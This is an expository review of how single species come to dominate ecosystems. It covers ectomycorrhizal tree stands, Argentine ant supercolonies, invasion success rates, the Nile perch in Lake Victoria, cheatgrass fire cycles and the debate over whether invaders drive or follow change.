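The nitrogen measurements fitted the idea that competing species inside the stands are short of nitrogen. Nitrate and ammonium were about three times as concentrated outside the stands as inside, a difference similar to the one at Ituri. Species from the surrounding forest did well in their usual soil but poorly when researchers transplanted them into the stands. Nitrogen isotopes in the fungi, soil and leaves were consistent with the fungi drawing nitrogen directly from decaying matter.

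*Oreomunnea* therefore seems to dominate despite its pathogens rather than by escaping them. The transplants are stronger evidence than a soil comparison alone, but the stands may differ from mixed forest in more than nitrogen.

Results from other forests are less consistent. Brookshire and Thomas compared 26 small watersheds in Trinidad over four years and found extremely low nitrate under stands of *Mora excelsa* (*Ecosystem Consequences of Tree Monodominance for Nitrogen Cycling in Lowland Tropical Forest*, 2013). *Mora* is one of the 26 dominant Amazon species but is not an ectomycorrhizal tree, so nitrogen can run short in a dominated stand without these fungi. McGuire argued that shared fungal networks do help seedlings survive near their parents (*Common ectomycorrhizal networks may maintain monodominance in a tropical rain forest*, 2007). Two studies of *Dicymbe* forest disagree on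 whether litter decays more slowly there than in mixed forest.

### Do the fungi matter beyond a few stands?

In 43 large forest plots worldwide, from the tropics to the boreal zone, with about 2.8 million trees, both ectomycorrhizal and arbuscular species had fewer saplings per adult where their own adults were denser. The drop was smaller for ectomycorrhizal species. Arbuscular species also had more saplings near other arbuscular species, which may help a diverse forest keep ectomycorrhizal trees out. The analysis used only one census per plot, though, so it shows where saplings stood but not which ones had died.

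*Soil fungal networks maintain local dominance of ectomycorrhizal trees* reports a ten-year study of seedling survival in southern China, which recorded 17,824 seedlings in 1,200 one-metre squares checked every spring. Ectomycorrhizal seedlings survived better near adults of their own species, and arbuscular seedlings survived worse. But *Differences in Density Dependence among Tree Mycorrhizal Types Affect Tree Species Diversity* reports that in a forest in eastern China, ectomycorrhizal saplings suffered more than arbuscular saplings from crowding by their own species. Among adults, the arbuscular trees suffered more. The protection seems to vary with the forest and the age of the tree.

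If the fungi help single species take over, forests with more ectomycorrhizal trees should contain fewer species. Jiang, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mycorrhizal symbioses and tree diversity in global forest communities* with 442,384 inventory plots, which they thinned to 4,090 so that well-studied regions would not be overrepresented. After allowing for climate, soil and plot size, they found that in wet forests at low latitudes, the number of species fell as the share of ectomycorrhizal trees rose. At high latitudes and in dry places, forests that mixed the two kinds of tree had the most species.

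A simpler explanation for the tropical result is that few tropical tree species are ectomycorrhizal, so a forest full of such trees has few species to draw on. Jiang and colleagues think this matters less than feedback between trees and soil, partly because something must first have made the ectomycorrhizal trees common. They accept that they cannot identify the mechanism from inventories and that they had relatively few tropical plots. In a separate analysis that ranked possible influences on the number of species, the ectomycorrhizal share was less important in the tropics than in temperate or boreal forests.

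The fungi may help trees only when there is enough rain. *Water, Density, and Fungi Jointly Shape Seedling Growth in Tropical Trees* (Pan, 2026) describes a year-long greenhouse experiment in Yunnan, China, on *Parashorea chinensis*, a dipterocarp. Dipterocarps are a family of ectomycorrhizal trees that dominates many forests in Southeast Asia. Researchers grew one, two or eight seedlings per pot in wet or dry soil, and treated some pots with fungicide to disrupt the fungi. The fungi improved growth in wet soil but gave no benefit in dry soil. Crowding also made drought much more harmful. More frequent droughts could therefore weaken the tree's advantage, though the experiment measured only seedling growth, not whether the seedlings displaced other species.

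### Dominance without the fungi, and fungi without dominance

Okoumé (*Aucoumea klaineana*), the most heavily logged timber tree in Central Africa, dominates stands without the help of ectomycorrhizal fungi. In *High diversity and variability of root-associated fungi in Aucoumea klaineana*, Guidosse, Roy and colleagues (2025) sequenced fungal DNA from its roots in Gabon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The fungi varied between kinds of stand, which shared no core group, and the researchers concluded that fungi were unlikely to cause the dominance. Okoumé needs strong light and establishes well on abandoned farmland. Shade-tolerant species replace it as the forest ages and the canopy closes, so its dominance is temporary, unlike that of *Gilbertiodendron*. In the Amazon, *Duroia hirsuta* forms single-species patches with the help of ants that defend it.

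The fungi are also not enough on their own to make a tree species dominant. According to *Soil microbial community response to ectomycorrhizal dominance in diverse neotropical montane forests*, about 14 other ectomycorrhizal tree species grow at the Panama sites, and all of them are scarce. Only *Oreomunnea* dominates stands there.

Even where one species dominates, the other trees are not necessarily less diverse. *Effects of soil nutrient availability on the development of tropical monodominance* (Mijango Ramos, 2021) compared *Oreomunnea* stands with nearby mixed forest on the same bedrock at four sites. The soils mostly differed, which suggests that the trees had changed them. The diversity of the remaining species was unaffected, but their composition varied less between stands than it did in mixed forest. The stands seem to favour species that tolerate their soil.

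### Why the number of similar species matters

Southeast Asia is a puzzle for any explanation of single-species dominance based on ectomycorrhizal fungi. It has hundreds of ectomycorrhizal tree species, yet many of them share the canopy with one another and with arbuscular mycorrhizal trees. Single-species ectomycorrhizal stands are better known from South America, where a local forest may have only a few ectomycorrhizal species. In *Geographical Variation in Community Divergence*, Fukami, Nakajima and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to ask whether the number of species could explain this difference between the regions.

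Their model forest patch had 1,000 sites, each with room for one tree. Seeds arrived from a regional pool of 100 arbuscular species and between one and 20 ectomycorrhizal ones. At every step, 40% of the trees died, and the strongest competitor among the arriving seeds took each empty site. A seed's competitive ability was:

C = (1 − |H − R|) × S

H describes the site's conditions and R the conditions that suit the species, both on a scale from 0 to 1. S, the effect of the site's previous tree on the soil, is 1.1 if that tree was the same species, between 1 and 1.1 if it was another species with the same kind of fungi, and 1 if it was a species with the other kind.

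A perfectly suited arbuscular seed therefore scores 1 on a site that an ectomycorrhizal tree has just vacated. A seed of the previous tree's species scores 1.1 × (1 − |H − R|), so it beats the arbuscular seed if its mismatch with the site, |H − R|, is below about 0.09. A modest soil effect thus lets a species keep a site that suits a rival better, but only if the site also suits that species fairly well.

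When all the ectomycorrhizal species had values of R close to the best one, patches with identical conditions ended up with either a single dominant ectomycorrhizal species or none at all. The outcome depended on which species established early, which is known as a priority effect. When the species varied more in R, several ectomycorrhizal species often shared a patch, and single-species dominance became less common.

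The size of the pool mattered only indirectly, by changing which traits made a species common. With few ectomycorrhizal species, those best suited to the conditions became the most abundant, so natural selection should push all of them towards the best trait value. With 20, soil effects between so many pairs of species let some poorly suited ones become just as common. Selection should then keep the species different, so none should become fit enough to dominate. The researchers inferred these effects of selection from the abundances, since traits did not evolve in the model.

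Fukami and colleagues counted a patch as monodominant if its only ectomycorrhizal species held at least 25% of the sites, a much lower threshold than in the Amazon survey. The result also required each species to benefit from its own soil at least as much as from that of other ectomycorrhizal species. When species benefited more from each other's soil, they usually coexisted. *Oreomunnea* seedlings did worse in their own soil, so the benefit would have to come from depriving rivals of nitrogen.

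The model implies that ectomycorrhizal species should differ more from one another in Borneo than in Peru. The researchers found no such pattern in any of four leaf traits, but they could easily have missed it because they had data on only 13 ectomycorrhizal species from clay soils in Peru and three from sandy soils.

### What the frequencies imply

The Amazon count supports the claim that competition in tropical forests usually leaves many species sharing the canopy, although *Gilbertiodendron* is an exception. If the true share of monodominant plots were four times the recorded share, it would still be only about 10%.

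That share varies across the tropics. Stands of one genus, *Gilbertiodendron*, make up about 11% of the vegetation in the Sangha Trinational, while in the Amazon dominance is highest on soils that cover roughly a sixth of the region. For a particular forest, the soil and the number of species able to grow there are a better guide than the average.

Single-species dominance can also be rare even if it lasts a long time. A *Gilbertiodendron* stand can last for millennia, but such stands may be rare because their seeds seldom travel far enough to start new ones.

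## Argentine ants: takeover by colonies that do not fight each other

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, spread along 6,000 kilometres of European coast in about a century, mostly because people moved it, whereas a *Gilbertiodendron* stand needs millennia to spread a few kilometres. The ant comes from the floodplains of the Paraná and Paraguay rivers in South America and now lives on every other continent with a Mediterranean climate. It is an invasive species, one that people bring to a new region, where it spreads and does harm. Its Mediterranean invasion probably began in Portugal in the 1890s, according to *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant*. New Zealanders first detected the ant in Auckland in 1990.

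Few native ants survive the arrival of Argentine ants. In an area that Andrew Suarez and colleagues followed for eight years, the number of native ant species fell from 23 to two, according to the Illinois News Bureau. As the native ants disappeared, the Argentine ants took over the sugar sources that had fed native workers. Their dominance is therefore partly self-reinforcing, since each displaced colony leaves food for more Argentine ants.

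### Fewer fights, more workers

Most ants attack workers from other colonies of their own species, which they recognise by waxy chemicals on the body. In South America, Argentine ants from neighbouring colonies often fight. In most places they have invaded, ants mix freely between neighbouring nests, and even workers from nests many kilometres apart do not fight when researchers put them together. Biologists call a network of nests a supercolony if its ants do not fight each other and it is too large for ants from distant nests to meet.

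The usual explanation for the ants' success is that their colonies do not use up workers and time defending territory against neighbouring colonies. They can therefore raise more workers on the same ground. A colony with more workers finds more food and wins more contests over it, and the extra food supports still more workers. Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues (1999) tested this idea in *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations* by comparing the genetics, behaviour and ecology of Argentine ants in their native and introduced ranges.

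In 2000, Neil Tsutsui and colleagues extended the comparison by putting workers from different nests together to see whether they fought, and by comparing the nests' DNA. In Argentina, the groups of nests that tolerated one another were 200 to 800 metres across. In California, a single supercolony stretched from San Diego to Ukiah, north of San Francisco, according to a university report (McDonald, 2000, *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation*). The ants in California were also much less genetically varied than those in Argentina.

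In 1999, David Holway tested the last step, whether greater numbers bring in more food, by setting out baits in the riverside woods of northern California. Native species that found baits quickly tended to lose them to others, while those that could hold a bait tended to arrive late. Argentine ants were good at both finding and holding baits, which Holway linked to the size of their colonies.

Laboratory experiments support the earlier steps. Argentine ant colonies grow to have more workers when their neighbours are peaceful than when they are hostile. In *Colony-structure variation and interspecific competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant*, researchers reared colonies of a native ant, *Forelius mccooki*, alongside pairs of Argentine ant colonies. The native ants produced fewer eggs when the two Argentine colonies tolerated each other than when they fought.

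In the Lotka–Volterra model, a species can exclude another just because its own members stop fighting each other. Two species coexist when a11 = a22 = 1, a12 = 0.5 and a21 = 0.8. If members of species 1 stop fighting each other and a11 falls to 0.7, species 1 alone settles at an abundance of 1/0.7, or 1.43, instead of 1. A few individuals of species 2 that then arrive have a growth rate of r2·(1 − 0.8 × 1.43), or about −0.14·r2, so they die out. They die out because species 1 is more abundant, even though each of its members does the same harm to species 2 as before.

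It is less clear how far this explains other invasions. House mice, wild boar, starlings and house sparrows cooperate with their own kind and have spread widely, but Devegili and colleagues (2025) note that the effect of such cooperation on invasion success is poorly understood. Other factors also matter even among Argentine ants. Japan has several supercolonies, one of which has spread much more successfully than the rest. Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile*, link the difference to the breadth of each supercolony's diet.

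### The European supercolony

For *Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002), researchers collected about 5,000 workers from one nest in each of 33 places between Italy and the Atlantic coast of Spain in the spring of 2000. In each trial, they put one worker from each of two places in a small vial for ten minutes. In 98% of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility at all.

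The 33 populations along the coast fell into two supercolonies. Thirty belonged to the main one and three, all in eastern Spain, to the Catalonian one. The effective number of supercolonies, weighted by population count, is about 1.2. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. In 235 of the 241 trials that paired ants from different supercolonies, at least one ant died.

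Ants from distant nests of the same supercolony inspected each other about as often as nestmates did, tapping each other with their antennae an average of 9.1 times in ten minutes, compared with 9.4 times for nestmates. The hostility between supercolonies seems to be inherited rather than acquired from food or surroundings. Ants from the two supercolonies still killed each other after 18 months in the laboratory, when every worker had hatched there and lived in the same conditions.

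*Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports that the main European supercolony and the dominant Argentine ants of Japan and California tolerate one another and probably descend from the same first introduction. Moffett (2019) treats them as one colony that also covers 2,800 kilometres of Australia and 900 kilometres of New Zealand's North Island and might have a trillion ants in California alone.

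### Why the fighting stopped, or whether it did

Tsutsui and colleagues attributed the lost aggression to a genetic bottleneck, the loss of genetic variety that occurs when a few individuals found a population. If the founders carried only one or two versions of the genes behind the recognition chemicals, all their descendants would smell alike, and colonies would treat their neighbours as family. Ants in the south-eastern United States fit this explanation. *The diminutive supercolony* reported 47 genetic variants at seven DNA markers in colonies there, which fought fiercely, and 23 in the same number of Californian colonies, which did not fight.

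The European ants fit this explanation less well. Giraud and colleagues compared 17 DNA markers and found that the European ants had only 28% fewer variants than a population from Argentina. Their simulations suggested that at least 6 to 13 mated queens had founded the European population, too many for it to have lost nearly all its variety in recognition genes by chance. If general genetic similarity prevented fighting, the less similar populations within the main supercolony should also have been less tolerant of each other, but the researchers found no such relationship across 402 pairs.

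Giraud and colleagues proposed instead that selection removed the rare recognition cues, a process they called "genetic cleansing". Argentine ants arriving in a new country leave many of their parasites and competitors behind, so their nests become crowded and colonies meet more often. A colony with a common cue meets mostly ants that smell like itself, so it fights less and grows faster than a colony with a rare cue, which fights nearly every colony it meets. The most common cue therefore becomes even more common until the others disappear, which would make this a case of self-reinforcing dominance within a single species. Giraud and colleagues inferred this process from patterns in neutral DNA. They did not identify the recognition genes or observe a rare cue declining.

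Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, found that the ants also form supercolonies of largely unrelated individuals in their native South America, though these were only 25 to 500 metres across. This contradicts both explanations, which assume that the ants changed their way of life after leaving. The study covered 158 nests in ten populations, four of them native. Nests from the same genetic group never fought, while more than 71% of pairs of nests from different groups did.

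*Dynamics and genetic structure of Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range* (2009) confirmed this along a 3-kilometre stretch of road in the Otamendi reserve, north of Buenos Aires. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues tested neighbouring nests for aggression and separately grouped the nests by DNA. Both methods identified the same 11 supercolonies, which were between 1 and 515 metres long.

On this view, introduced Argentine ants seemed less aggressive than native ones because of where researchers took their samples. Two nests a kilometre apart usually belong to different supercolonies in Argentina, but nearly always to the same one in California. When Vogel and colleagues accounted for supercolony membership, they found no difference in behaviour between native and introduced ants.

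This corrects the usual explanation without overturning it. Supercolonies fight along their borders, so size alone can spare an ant most of its fights and save workers, even if no ant has become more tolerant. In a round supercolony 500 metres across, 19% of the ground lies within 25 metres of the edge, compared with 0.2% in one 50 kilometres across.

Supercolonies probably grow so large abroad partly because few of them arrived. The world's introduced supercolonies go back to at least seven founding events outside the native area, so a new colony often had a whole coast without rivals of its own species. The south-eastern United States probably received several separate introductions, and its colonies remained small and hostile to each other. If so, the number of founders matters because it determines the number of rival groups, regardless of its effect on the recognition genes.

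Another reason may be weaker competition from other species. In South America, Argentine ants often share floodplain woodland with the red imported fire ant, a destructive invader elsewhere, according to *An experimental study of competition between fire ants and Argentine ants*. Supercolonies there also come and go quickly. Pedersen and colleagues sampled 12 on the same 3 kilometres of the Otamendi road in 1999, and only one remained six years later, a loss of about a third each year. Vogel and colleagues do not know what destroyed the others, but suspect competition and disturbance.

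### Can a supercolony last?

Worker ants do not normally breed but pass on their genes by helping relatives that do, so natural selection should favour workers only if they help their kin. In an Argentine ant nest with many queens, workers are no more closely related to one another than to ants elsewhere in the supercolony. A mutation that made larvae grow into queens rather than workers could therefore spread and eventually leave the colony with too few workers.

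In Argentina, a supercolony weakened in this way would probably lose territory to another, so competition between supercolonies could preserve cooperation within them. Competition is a much weaker check in Europe, where the main supercolony has only one large neighbour along thousands of kilometres of coast. Vogel and colleagues expect such decay to take far longer than six years, and even a century may be too short to reveal it.

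Rival supercolonies stop each other from spreading. Jaquiéry and colleagues (2005) studied the border between the main and Catalonian supercolonies, where some rival nests lie less than 30 metres apart. None of the 332 ants whose DNA they tested had mixed ancestry. Mothapo and Wossler also found mutually hostile supercolonies in South Africa (*Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, 2011). The species therefore dominates more completely than any one supercolony does.

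Dry ground is another barrier. In an experiment published in 2006, Sean Menke and David Holway used drip irrigation to water dry scrub in southern California. Argentine ants moved further into the watered plots than into the dry ones, and they retreated after the water stopped. Having many workers does not help a species hold ground where it cannot keep its nests moist, so dry land can be a refuge for native ants.

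### Collapse in New Zealand

In New Zealand, many Argentine ant populations disappeared without any campaign to remove them. Cooling, Hartley and colleagues (2012) revisited 150 sites where the ants had been recorded and found none at 40% of them (*The widespread collapse of an invasive species*). Populations survived for an average of 14.1 years. Many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two nests with few workers.

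The researchers suspected a disease, according to the Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand*. Argentine ants there are genetically very similar, so a pathogen that can kill one may be able to kill most of them. Felden and colleagues (2024) add that invasive ants live at high densities, which helps infections spread. Workers moving between nests could also carry a disease across a whole supercolony, so the features that let the ants outnumber their rivals could also cause many nests to collapse at once.

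A suitable pathogen has been harder to identify. In 2015, *Invasive ants carry novel viruses in their new range* described a new virus in Argentine ants and found that the New Zealand ants also carried deformed wing virus, which kills honeybees. Both viruses were multiplying in the ants. The new virus also occurs in Argentina and Australia, so its presence alone cannot explain why populations failed in New Zealand.

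The evidence that disease causes collapse is stronger for the tawny crazy ant, another South American invader that forms supercolonies. LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, followed 15 populations in North America over nine years and traced their collapse to a pathogen. Populations also collapsed after the researchers introduced the pathogen. So disease can destroy populations of this kind, whether or not it did so in New Zealand.

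*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* offers a different explanation, that the ants eat too much of their prey. Argentine ants eat the most animal food at the front of an invasion and less the longer they hold a site, eventually less than in South America. But the Illinois researchers linked the change in diet to the sugar that became available as native ants disappeared. Either cause could shift the diet towards sugar, and neither explanation shows that the New Zealand ants starved.

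Surveys in California show no comparable collapse. Menke and Holway (2020) revisited 145 places in coastal southern California after 12 to 14 years and found that the share with Argentine ants had fallen only from 85% to 79%. If Moffett is right that the dominant ants of California and New Zealand belong to one supercolony, genetic uniformity alone cannot explain the New Zealand collapse. Uniformity may allow populations to fail together, while climate, food or a local disease determines where they do. Cooling and colleagues found signs that climate matters, and expected warming to let the New Zealand populations last slightly longer.

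Native ants can return once the invaders have gone. In Auckland, ant communities at formerly invaded sites resembled those at sites the Argentine ants had never reached, according to *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*. Recovery was patchier at Jasper Ridge, a reserve in northern California where Argentine ants still live. Stanford reports that between 1994 and 2020, the area they occupied shrank by 27% in spring surveys and 30% in autumn surveys. The native winter ant's range grew by 70% in the spring surveys, but the ranges of two other native species shrank in at least one season, and those of two more stayed about the same.

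## How often invasive species displace native ones

Few introduced species spread as far as the Argentine ant or displace as many natives. In 2023 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published a global assessment of invasive species. According to its *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, people have introduced more than 37,000 alien species that are now established outside their native range. More than 3,500 of these, or about one in ten, have documented harmful effects. This fraction leaves out species that arrived and died out, and it counts unstudied species as harmless.

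### From arrival to harm

An invasion has several stages. People carry a species to a new region, where some individuals escape or are released. The species becomes established if it forms a self-sustaining wild population, and invasive if it then spreads and does harm. It can fail at any stage, so its chance of becoming invasive is the product of its chances of passing each one.

The British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed that about 10% of species pass each step from transport to invasion, a pattern ecologists call the tens rule. Of 1,000 species that people transport, 100 would reach the wild, ten would establish and one would become invasive. Williamson accepted anything from 5% to 20% as a fit, so between one in 400 and one in 25 of the species that reach the wild could become invasive under the rule.

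Even so, most of the data don't fit the rule. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) found that only 28% of 74 tests gave rates within Williamson's range. Vertebrates succeed much more often than the rule predicts. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found that about half of those that people moved between the two continents passed each step. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) calculated separate worldwide rates for mammals and birds. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives a rough overall rate.

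| | Introduced species that establish | Established species that become invasive | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | 17% |

For plants, Williamson's evidence came from small groups of species in Great Britain and Australia. In *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024), Pfadenhauer and Bradley used a database of 9,501 established species. On average, 17% of the established alien plants in a country were invasive, compared with 25% on a continent. The rate probably rises with area because one harmful population is enough to make a species count as invasive for the whole region. In well-sampled places the rate ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, so no single percentage applies everywhere. *Resident Parasitoids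 and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* (2026) cites a proposal to replace the tens rule with a 25% rule for plants and invertebrates.

The IPBES figure for plants is lower. The Invasive Species Centre reports the IPBES figures as 6% of alien plants, 22% of invertebrates, 14% of vertebrates and 11% of microbes. Part of the gap is probably because the lists include different species and require different amounts of evidence of harm.

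Simberloff and colleagues defend the tens rule by arguing that many failed introductions go unreported. If someone releases a few birds and nobody sees them again, the failure may leave no record, and the recorded success rate will be too high. This argument is strongest for the step from release to establishment. It is less able to explain why so many established species spread, because established populations are easier to find.

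Whether a species establishes itself also depends on how many individuals are released. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined studies of many kinds of animals and plants and found that the number released made the most difference between ten and 100 individuals. A small group can die out by chance even where a larger one would almost certainly survive. A species can therefore fail several times and then succeed without becoming a better competitor.

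These rates are a poor measure of displacement, because a species can count as invasive for damaging crops or simply for spreading widely. Finding out whether and how an invader has displaced natives requires studying particular cases.

### Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria in East Africa once had about 500 species of haplochromine cichlids that lived nowhere else. *The Fish Fauna of Lake Victoria*, by Witte, Kishe-Machumu and colleagues, describes 15 feeding groups among these mostly small fish. Some scraped algae from rocks, some crushed snails, and others ate fish. From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, haplochromines made up more than 80% of catches near the lake bed.

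Fishing had already depleted the larger native fish. In 1905 a standard net caught 50 to 100 native tilapias, a group of larger cichlids, in a night. By 1970 it caught fewer than 0.5 on average. By then, people had introduced four other tilapia species and the Nile perch, a large predator, to improve catches.

The perch remained scarce for more than 25 years. In the 1980s its numbers rose sharply, and the haplochromines almost vanished from all but the shallowest waters. Haplochromines may have delayed the perch's increase by eating its eggs and larvae and competing with its young for food. *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution* suggests that fishing removed enough haplochromines in the Nyanza Gulf, in Kenya, for young perch to survive there. Adult perch then ate haplochromines in other parts of the lake, which allowed more young perch to survive. On this account,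 whichever group was abundant could suppress the other, which is a priority effect.

A study that Witte and colleagues cite found instead that the perch population grew exponentially with no outside trigger. A population that doubles every two years grows almost 6,000-fold in 25 years, but ten years before the end it is only about 3% of its final size, so it could easily go unnoticed for most of that time. The two accounts differ on whether the perch passed the invasion criterion from the start. The haplochromines also disappeared from areas where nobody fished for them, so fishing cannot explain the whole collapse.

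Nutrient pollution makes the cause harder to isolate. Soil and nutrients had been washing into the lake since the 1930s as the population around it grew. In the 1980s, cyanobacteria blooms became common, and oxygen and water clarity fell. Haplochromines choose mates partly by colour, and clearer parts of the lake have more coexisting species. Murky water may therefore have led species to interbreed and made it harder for the fish to survive.

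Estimates of how many haplochromine species Lake Victoria lost range from about 200 to nearly all 500. The website Vision in Cichlids gives the lower figure only as a possibility. The loss is hard to count because the lake is too large to search completely and some biologists have questioned whether all the named haplochromines are separate species, though ecological studies support many of the distinctions. After heavy fishing reduced the Nile perch in the 1990s, about 20 haplochromine species began to recover. *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* reports the return of native fish that had been thought extinct. Some of the survivors now differ in body form and habits from their ancestors of the 1970s.

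The perch shared dominance of the lake with the introduced Nile tilapia and a small native fish, *Rastrineobola argentea*, whose total mass roughly quadrupled after the haplochromines collapsed. The Nile tilapia is a better example of competitive exclusion than the perch, because it replaced the native tilapias almost completely before the perch became dominant. But fishing had already made the native tilapias scarce.

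### Cheatgrass and fire

Cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*) is an annual grass from Eurasia that reached western North America in the late nineteenth century. It spread through land that cattle and sheep had overgrazed, and by about 1930 it occupied most of its present range. Much of that range is sagebrush country, where bare ground separates shrubs and clumps of perennial grass.

Cheatgrass sprouts in autumn, takes up water early in spring, and dies by early summer. The dead grass fills the gaps between the shrubs, so a fire that would once have burned out can now spread. Fire kills big sagebrush, which cannot resprout and has to return from seed. Enough cheatgrass seed survives in the soil for the grass to come back within a year or two and fuel the next fire.

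In 2013, Jennifer Balch and colleagues compared satellite records of burned ground with vegetation maps across the Great Basin, the dry region between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. Between 2000 and 2009, 13% of the land dominated by cheatgrass burned, compared with 0.5–6% for other vegetation types. If sagebrush needed 50 years without fire to recover, a site would have a 50% chance of going that long without burning at the cheatgrass rate (0.87⁵) and a 73% chance at a rate of 6% a decade.

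Cheatgrass dominance is therefore self-reinforcing. Cheatgrass competes with native seedlings for water, but fire removes adult shrubs that it could not displace by competition alone. Healthy perennial grasses can keep cheatgrass sparse, which is why overgrazing helped it establish. In 2018 Bethany Bradley and colleagues estimated that it covered at least 15% of the ground across almost a third of the Great Basin. Its dominance has lasted about a century, but sagebrush survives across much of the region.

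### Drivers or passengers

Overfishing preceded the Nile perch boom, and overgrazing preceded the spread of cheatgrass. In such cases, an invader might become abundant because something else has already removed the natives. MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, tested this by removing the invaders. Natives should recover if the invaders were driving the change, but removal should make little difference if the invaders were only passengers.

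MacDougall and Turkington worked in a type of oak meadow in south-western Canada and the north-western United States. Only 1–5% of this habitat remains, and people have long suppressed the fires that once burned through it. Alien plants make up about a third of the region's species but 80–90% of the plant mass in the meadows. For three years, the researchers mowed or weeded out the two dominant grasses, *Poa pratensis* and *Dactylis glomerata*, in different seasons and on soils of different depths. They also sowed seeds of other species to test whether those plants were absent because of competition or because no seeds had arrived.

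When the dominant grasses were removed, 36 of 79 plant species did not respond or declined. Didham and colleagues (2005), who reviewed the experiment, note that most of the growth that replaced the grasses came from native broad-leaved plants already in the plots, with very few new arrivals. Some sown native seedlings survived under dense grass, but more survived where the grasses had been removed. The plants least like the grasses responded most. If the grasses had become dominant mainly by taking resources, the species most similar to them should have gained most from their removal.

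MacDougall and Turkington concluded that the grasses were mainly passengers of the change, and that fire suppression and a shortage of native seed explained more. But their results also show substantial competition, since the other 43 species presumably benefited from mowing or weeding. Three years is also a short time for perennial plants. Didham and colleagues also point out that if an invader has changed a place irreversibly, removing it will not bring the natives back, even though the invader caused the loss.

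A seeding experiment gave clearer evidence in southern California, where annual grasses from abroad have replaced native perennials across millions of hectares. In 2003 Eric Seabloom and colleagues reported that native perennials sown into the annual grassland established there and strongly reduced the annuals. The natives could therefore increase from low numbers among established invaders. They were the stronger competitors, but they were scarce because past disturbance had removed them and few of their seeds arrived.

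Many cases combine both causes. Didham and colleagues describe an invasive gecko in Hawaii that ate enough insects to reduce the numbers of a native gecko, but only where human changes to the habitat had concentrated the insects. Bauer calls invaders "back-seat drivers" when they need disturbance to establish themselves and then cause further change. Cheatgrass fits this description well.

### Lost enemies and diverse communities

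Some invaders spread because they have left behind the parasites and herbivores that specialise in them. Without these enemies, crowding slows a species' population growth less, so the species can become more abundant. Crowding similarly limits Argentine ants less when neighbouring colonies don't fight, and they become more abundant.

Introduced species leave many of their diseases and parasites behind. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 European plant species that had become established in the United States. On average, each species was infected by 84% fewer kinds of fungi and 24% fewer kinds of viruses there than in Europe. Plants that had lost more of their diseases were more widely reported as harmful. The same year, Mark Torchin and colleagues found that introduced animals had about half as many parasite species as the same animals in their native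 ranges.

Species that never become invasive also lose enemies, so finding that an invader has fewer enemies does not prove that this caused the invasion. Jeschke and colleagues found that 54% of 106 tests supported the enemy explanation, though some of these measured only whether introduced populations had fewer parasites or less damage. Introducing the enemies later is a more direct test. South American water hyacinth reached Lake Victoria in 1989 and covered long stretches of shore. People then introduced two weevils that eat it, and in 1998 it declined sharply. However, heavy cloud during an El Niño had reduced the light, and rising water and waves had broken up the mats, so the weevils may have caused only part of the decline.

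A community with many species might resist invaders because it leaves fewer resources unused. Jeschke and colleagues collected 129 tests of this idea, and only 29% supported it, although 55% of the marine tests did. Many of the tests compared the numbers of native and alien species in different places, which can hide resistance. Warm, wet or varied places suit both groups, so regions with more native species often have more alien species too, even if each additional native species makes a small plot harder to invade.

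Diversity seems to do more to keep invaders from becoming common than to keep them out. In 2004, Jonathan Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik combined the results of plant experiments and found that competitors, herbivores and greater diversity all reduced the establishment or growth of invaders, but seldom kept them out altogether. Pfadenhauer and Bradley also found higher invasion rates in the tropics than elsewhere, even though tropical plant life is richer.

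Later tests gave less support than earlier ones to each of the six hypotheses that Jeschke and colleagues examined. Researchers may have started with the species in which they expected the strongest effects, and journals may have preferred positive results while a hypothesis was new.

### Extinction and the role of competition

IPBES's *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems* reports that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. They contributed to the other 44% alongside causes such as habitat loss, and the percentage does not measure how much each cause contributed.

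Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla questioned such figures in 2004, arguing that much of the evidence linking invaders to extinctions was anecdotal or correlational. Their examples included North American freshwater mussels, which many people believed the invasive zebra mussel was wiping out. According to Didham and colleagues, Gurevitch and Padilla pointed out that these mussels were already disappearing before the zebra mussel arrived, after decades of pollution, overharvesting and habitat damage.

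Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied in 2005 with a count of 680 extinct animal species. They could find causes for only 170, and invasive species contributed to 91 of those. That is 54% of the extinctions with a known cause but 13% of the total. The true share could be well above 13%, since the causes of the other 510 extinctions are unknown.

Introduced predators and diseases have caused many extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes, but Mark Davis found in 2003 that biologists could attribute very few extinctions to competition from a new species. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached a similar conclusion for island plants in 2008, finding that oceanic islands had gained about as many established alien plant species as they had natives, while few natives had died out. New Zealand, for example, has roughly 2,000 native plant species and about as many established aliens, so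 the total has nearly doubled.

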